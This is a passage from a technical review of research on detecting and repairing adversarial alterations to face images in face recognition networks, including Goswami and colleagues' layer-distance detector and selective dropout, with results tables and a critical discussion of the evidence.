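In *FaceGuard*, Deb, Liu and Jain (2020) compared their detector with nine others, including the one based on layer distances. They trained the nine on images from CASIA-WebFace, which has photographs of 10,575 people, using six types of attack. They tested them on 9,164 real photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild and, for each attack, an equal number of altered ones. All six types were in the training data, so this test should have been easier than the held-out attack test.

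The layer-distance detector averaged 79.4%. It did best, at 91.3%, on PGD, a common attack that builds up a faint perturbation in many small steps. It scored 53.0%, little better than guessing, on an attack that warps the geometry of the face. A plain binary network, which learns to sort images into real and altered, averaged 97.5%.

Deb and colleagues explained that a face matcher's inner layers mainly encode identity and don't seem to contain much that distinguishes altered faces. This fits the result for warping, since the network may process a slightly warped face as an ordinary face of somebody else. But they did not test the explanation separately, and the scores of 76.5 to 91.3% on the other five attacks show that the layers hold some useful information. The problem may also lie in the detector, which reduces a whole layer to a single distance from one average face and so discards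 most of the detail.

The comparison calls for caution. Deb and colleagues were promoting their own detector, which they said scored 99.8%. They used the same fixed threshold for every detector, while Goswami and colleagues reported accuracy at the equal error rate, so the two teams' figures aren't directly comparable. Deb and colleagues also wrote that they ran all the existing methods from their developers' public code, but none of the links they listed is labelled as the layer-distance detector.

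The plain network also did poorly on unfamiliar attacks. When Deb and colleagues trained it on only three of the six attack types, it scored 68.6%, 50.0% and 50.2% on the other three. They did not report this test for the layer-distance detector.

### Other layer-based detectors

Others had already looked for attacks in a network's responses, and the journal version credited two teams that published in 2017. Metzen and colleagues trained a neural network on the responses of inner layers. Lu and colleagues converted responses near the end of a network into simple codes, which they gave to a support vector machine. Goswami and colleagues added the use of a distance from the average at every layer, and the application to faces.

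Massoli, Carrara and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks*, called the journal version the most relevant earlier work on detecting tampered faces, but objected that it covered only networks that assign faces to known people. The objection is partly fair for the learned perturbations, which target that kind of output, but Goswami and colleagues measured the effects on face verification throughout. Massoli and colleagues replaced the single average face with 500, one for each person in their data, and tracked an image's distance from all of them through 16 layers. In principle, this could help separate the effects of identity from those of alteration. But in the test by Deb and colleagues, the two versions of this detector averaged only 69.2% and 70.1%.

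Many detectors that do well in ordinary tests fail against an attacker who knows about them, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far point out in *Learning to Verify* (2026). Goswami and colleagues did not report a test against such an attacker.

Some recent detectors train only on clean images, so they don't depend on a list of known attacks. In *Pulling Back the Curtain*, Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025) attach small networks to the inner layers and train them to group images of the same class tightly, which makes altered images easier to spot as outliers. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) train small networks to reconstruct the responses of earlier layers from those of the last layer. For an altered image, the reconstruction is often badly wrong at one or a few layers. Their detector combines this check with another on the network's output. It compares one image's layer responses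 with each other, whereas the 2018 detector compared each layer's response with an average over other people's faces.

On ImageNet, the combined detector ranked a random altered image above a random clean one 91 to almost 100% of the time, depending on the attack. In the hardest test, the attacker knew about the detector. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the system then withstood only 21 to 23% of attacks on small everyday images. Combining the detector with a classifier trained on attacks raised this to about 93%, so the detector may be more useful as one layer of defence than on its own.

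False alarms also remain a problem. Yun and colleagues found that their detector flagged too many clean images when these differed greatly from the ones used to set its threshold. Resetting the threshold with clean images of the new kind brought false alarms back to about 5%. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) describes a related problem in networks split between two devices, where noise on the connection can make the responses to clean and altered images overlap.

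A layer-based detector is also specific to the network it was built for. An operator who replaced VGG-Face with a newer matcher would have to compute new layer averages and retrain the detector. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) instead adapts an existing detector to the new network. Overall, this worked better than training a new detector, though training from scratch was still competitive when there was very little data.

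Researchers are also rethinking how to use layer responses. In *NeuroTrace*, Eshete (2026) argues that detectors which treat parts of a network in isolation miss how information passes from one layer to the next, and so models that flow. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far use layer patterns only during training, to help a second network learn to check the first one's answers. Most of the improvement came from training the second network on attacks designed to challenge it, while the layer patterns mainly raised its accuracy on clean images.

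*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) still lists detection among the main defences for face verification. But Mizrahi, Yun, Vashagh and their colleagues tested their recent detectors on general images of things like animals, vehicles and house numbers, so it is unclear how well the detectors would work on faces.

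## Restoring accuracy by disabling filters, and how the work was taken up

A system that rejects every photograph its detector flags will also turn away people whose pictures are merely damaged. Goswami and colleagues wanted to match flagged photographs anyway. Many filters responded mainly to the alteration, so the researchers tried switching off the ones it disturbed most, a method they called selective dropout.

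### How selective dropout works

The first step is to score every filter. Goswami and colleagues took 10,000 Multi-PIE photographs and altered 2,000 of them with each of the five distortions. They ran the clean and altered versions of each photograph through the network and measured how much each filter's response changed. If r(C₁) is a filter's response to the first clean photograph and r(A₁) is its response to the altered version, the filter's score is:

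‖r(A₁) − r(C₁)‖ + ‖r(A₂) − r(C₂)‖ + … + ‖r(A₁₀₀₀₀) − r(C₁₀₀₀₀)‖

The double bars mean the straight-line size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

For example, two filters, F and G, might each produce only two numbers per image and be scored on two photographs. On the first photograph, F's response goes from (4, 1) to (4, 4), a change of 3. On the second, it goes from (2, 3) to (6, 6), a change of 5, so F scores 3 + 5 = 8. G's response goes from (5, 2) to (5, 3) on the first and from (3, 4) to (3, 2) on the second, so G scores 1 + 2 = 3. If the program had to switch off one, it would choose F.

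The program then adds up the filter scores in each layer, selects the layers with the highest totals, and sets the weights of the worst-scoring filters in each of those layers to zero. Goswami and colleagues tried different numbers of layers and shares of filters on the training photographs, and kept the combination that gave the best verification accuracy.

They also smoothed the image with a median filter before it entered the network. The filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 25 pixels in the five-by-five square around it. If four of the 25 are black and the rest have a brightness of about 150, the middle value is still about 150, so small specks disappear.

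The system disables filters only for photographs that the detector flags. When the detector flags only one photograph in a pair, the system compares that photograph's descriptor from the reduced network with the other's descriptor from the full network.

Ordinary dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, which discourages the network from relying too much on any one of them. The finished network normally uses them all. Selective dropout is applied to a finished network. It switches off the same filters for every flagged photograph and doesn't retrain the rest. It is more like pruning, in which engineers remove parts of a trained network to make it smaller.

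The score measures how much an alteration disturbs a filter, but not how useful the filter is for telling people apart, so the program may switch off a useful one. It also ignores how large a filter's response usually is. A change from 100 to 108 counts as much as a change from 1 to 9, so the program is more likely to switch off filters with large responses. Choosing the settings by verification accuracy limits the harm but doesn't change the order in which the program switches filters off.

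### How much accuracy came back

The table gives the GAR at 1% FAR, in percent, for the two networks that Goswami and colleagues tried to repair. The last column gives the share of lost accuracy that the two steps together restored. For example, LightCNN lost 47.7 percentage points on MEDS-II and regained 19.7 of them, or 41%.

| Collection | Matcher | Clean | Altered | Median filter only | Selective dropout only | Both | Share regained |
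|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaSC | LightCNN | 60.5 | 25.9 | 28.6 | 31.1 | 36.2 | 30% |
| PaSC | VGG-Face | 54.3 | 14.6 | 19.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 26% |
| MEDS-II | LightCNN | 89.3 | 41.6 | 52.5 | 57.4 | 61.3 | 41% |
| MEDS-II | VGG-Face | 78.4 | 30.5 | 33.9 | 36.7 | 40.6 | 21% |
| MBGC, 8 KB files | LightCNN | 86.9 | 75.4 | 77.6 | 81.7 | 86.2 | 94% |
| MBGC, 8 KB files | VGG-Face | 51.8 | 44.1 | 46.6 | 48.2 | 49.5 | 70% |
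| MBGC, 20 KB files | LightCNN | 88.5 | 75.9 | 78.4 | 82.1 | 86.4 | 83% |
| MBGC, 20 KB files | VGG-Face | 52.7 | 44.3 | 45.7 | 47.6 | 50.3 | 71% |

The conference paper covered only PaSC and MEDS-II, where the repair regained between a fifth and two fifths of the lost accuracy. VGG-Face's repaired score on PaSC was still less than half its clean score. Goswami and colleagues concluded that they could "recover from the attacks in many situations", which is generous for these results. They also said that restoring normal performance would need further work.

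The journal version added photographs from the Multiple Biometric Grand Challenge (MBGC). Goswami and colleagues compared 10,687 of these with the other 24,042, or about 257 million pairs, once using files compressed to 8 KB and once using 20 KB files. LightCNN regained nearly all of its lost accuracy on the smaller files, mainly because it had lost much less to begin with. Its gain of 10.8 percentage points was about the same as its gain of 10.3 on PaSC. VGG-Face gained only 5.4 and 6.0 points on MBGC, compared with about 10 on each of the other collections.

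The share of lost accuracy that VGG-Face regained when filters were disabled also depends on which of its conflicting clean scores is used. With the lower scores that the journal version gives elsewhere, the share would be 61% on PaSC and 34% on MEDS-II, instead of 26% and 21%. LightCNN's clean scores are almost the same throughout, so its results are more reliable.

Goswami and colleagues gave one altered score for each network and collection, covering all five distortions together. That score is not the average of the five separate scores. LightCNN's separate scores on distorted MEDS-II photographs average 62.4%, well above its 41.6% before repair in the repair test and slightly above its 61.3% after repair. Testing all the distortions together with a single threshold might explain the difference, but they did not say how they combined the distortions.

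It is therefore unclear which distortions the repair fixes. The median filter should remove most of the grid lines, since a line one pixel wide usually covers only about five of the 25 pixels in a five-by-five square. It should also remove much of the bit noise, which changes about four pixels in 25. But neither smoothing the image nor switching off some of the network's filters can restore eyes hidden behind a black band. The repair may have worked much better on lines and noise than one would expect from the combined scores, and hardly at all on the masks.

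### Smoothing, and removing too many filters

Selective dropout alone beat the median filter alone in all eight tests. For LightCNN on PaSC, the median filter added 2.7 points, selective dropout added 5.2, and the two together added 10.3, more than the sum of their separate gains. On MEDS-II, the combined gain was less than the sum of the separate gains there, so the two methods probably fixed some of the same damage.

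Ordinary smoothing sometimes contributed a large share of the improvement. It accounted for 4.8 of the 10.2 points that VGG-Face regained on PaSC, and it doesn't require examining any filters. The journal version lists other ways to clean an image before matching, such as JPEG compression and random resizing, but Goswami and colleagues compared their repair only with its own two parts. The results therefore don't show whether it was better than the alternatives available at the time.

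The number of filters to remove matters a good deal. The next table shows VGG-Face's GAR after repair, in percent, for different settings.

| Layers changed | PaSC, 3% of filters off | PaSC, 5% off | PaSC, 10% off | MEDS-II, 3% off | MEDS-II, 5% off | MEDS-II, 10% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.7 | 20.4 | 20.8 | 34.1 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| 3 | 22.7 | 24.8 | 19.3 | 38.6 | 40.6 | 41.2 |
| 5 | 20.3 | 19.1 | 18.7 | 40.1 | 39.4 | 37.5 |

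The main results for VGG-Face match those from disabling 5% of the filters in three layers. Disabling 10% raised the score slightly on MEDS-II but lowered it on PaSC from 24.8% to 19.3%, just below the 19.4% that the median filter achieved alone. Goswami and colleagues thought that more filters can be disabled when the photographs are better. An operator who chose the setting on good photographs could therefore lose the whole benefit of selective dropout on poor ones.

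The detector sometimes mistakes clean photographs for altered ones and sends them through the reduced network. Goswami and colleagues did not report how the repair affects a set containing only clean images.

### The failure against DeepFool

DeepFool had lowered VGG-Face's GAR on PaSC to 28.6%, and the repair raised it only to 28.8%, regaining less than 1% of the loss. At the equal error rate, the GAR fell from 79.8% to 79.5%.

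Goswami and colleagues also tried scoring the filters with a normalised inner product, a measure similar to cosine similarity that ignores the overall size of the responses. This raised the GAR at 1% FAR to 29.1% but lowered it to 78.0% at the equal error rate. On MEDS-II, DeepFool had not reduced accuracy, and the repair left the GAR almost unchanged at 78.7%. This suggests that the repair does little harm to good photographs, although the detector may have flagged few of them.

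Goswami and colleagues may have used DeepFool to choose which filters to disable, so unfamiliarity with it may not explain why the repair failed. In the conference paper, they described preparing their method for learned perturbations with a separate set of 1,680 Multi-PIE photographs, five of each person, and they may have done the same for the journal version.

A likelier explanation is that selective dropout works only when the damage is concentrated in a few filters. A black line strongly activates filters that detect edges, whereas a learned perturbation consists of many tiny changes that add up. If DeepFool disturbs most filters a little, switching off the worst-affected 5% leaves most of the disturbance in place. The filter scores for DeepFool would help test this, but Goswami and colleagues did not publish them.

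Goswami and colleagues found that a repair prepared on one distortion could help with a similar one, as with grid lines and bit noise, but they gave no figures. They wrote that "significantly dissimilar attacks" needed further research. They did not test an attacker who knows which filters are disabled and computes a perturbation against the reduced network.

### Citations and surveys

The journal version had 81 citations by 1 February 2024, according to Exaly's *List of Publications by Year* (2024), which covers Mayank Vatsa's papers. Among his papers from 2019, only an overview of methods for combining biometric measurements had more. The list has no entry for the conference paper, so the count understates the use of the work as a whole.

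Goswami and colleagues saw their work mainly as a defence. In the journal version's table of earlier research, they list the conference paper under detection and mitigation, but not under attack generation. Other researchers have also cited the work as evidence that face recognition is vulnerable. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a broad survey, presents it alongside studies of attacks, as an analysis of the robustness of face recognition systems. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), a survey that proposes a classification of attacks and defences, cites both versions. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* still cited the conference paper in 2024.

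*Recognizing Disguised Faces in the Wild* (2018), which Vatsa co-wrote, makes a stronger claim about vulnerability than the study does. It says that digital attacks quickly undermine deep networks, whereas older systems that rely on hand-designed features handle them well. The results for the five matchers don't support such a general contrast.

Deb and colleagues used the detector for comparison in their test, and Massoli and colleagues used it as their starting point. Both teams worked on recognising altered images, and neither independently tested selective dropout. The repair results in the conference and journal versions therefore still rest on the original team's own measurements.

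### The group's later work

Comparing defences is difficult when every team uses its own attacks and photographs. In 2018, Akhil Goel, Anirudh Singh, Agarwal, Vatsa and Richa Singh presented SmartBox, a software toolbox of existing methods for generating, detecting and repairing adversarial images of faces. Researchers can use it to test several defences against the same attacks. SmartBox had 26 citations by February 2024, according to Exaly.

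Goel and Singh were students at IIIT-Delhi, and the toolbox was the first part of a project that Vatsa and Richa Singh supervised. *Adversary detection tool* (2019) describes two further parts, a defence that reduces faint noise hidden in an image and a design that uses a blockchain (a shared record that is hard to alter unnoticed) for deep learning models.

In other work by the group in 2018, Agarwal, Singh, Vatsa and Ratha detected universal perturbations from the image's pixels alone, without using the inner layers of the face matcher. They condensed the pixels into a shorter list of numbers and classified that list with a support vector machine. The journal version reports that this was highly accurate. A universal perturbation adds the same pattern to every photograph, so a detector can learn the pattern without measuring its effects on a network.

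The same four researchers later tackled the 2018 detector's dependence on known attacks, which had reduced it almost to guessing in the held-out attack test. Their 2021 paper describes DAMAD, a "Database, Attack, and Model Agnostic Adversarial Perturbation Detector", intended to work across photograph collections, kinds of attack and networks. The University at Buffalo's *Adversarial Robustness and Deepfake Detection* page lists this paper and another by the four from 2024.

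In 2020, Richa Singh, Agarwal, Vatsa and two colleagues published an overview at the AAAI conference, *On the robustness of face recognition algorithms against attacks and bias*. It cites SmartBox and both versions of the 2018 study. It covers digital adversarial attacks alongside other threats, including showing a camera a fake face, wearing a disguise or makeup, and morphing, which blends images of different people. The overview treats disguise as a separate category, whereas the 2018 study had counted a beard-shaped mask as an adversarial attack.

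The overview also covers bias, and reports that age and gender affect the accuracy of modern face recognition, so a system can fail some people more often than others even when nobody has altered a photograph. *Attribute Aware Filter-Drop for Bias-Invariant Classification*, another 2020 paper on Vatsa's list, applies the idea of switching off filters to bias instead of altered images.
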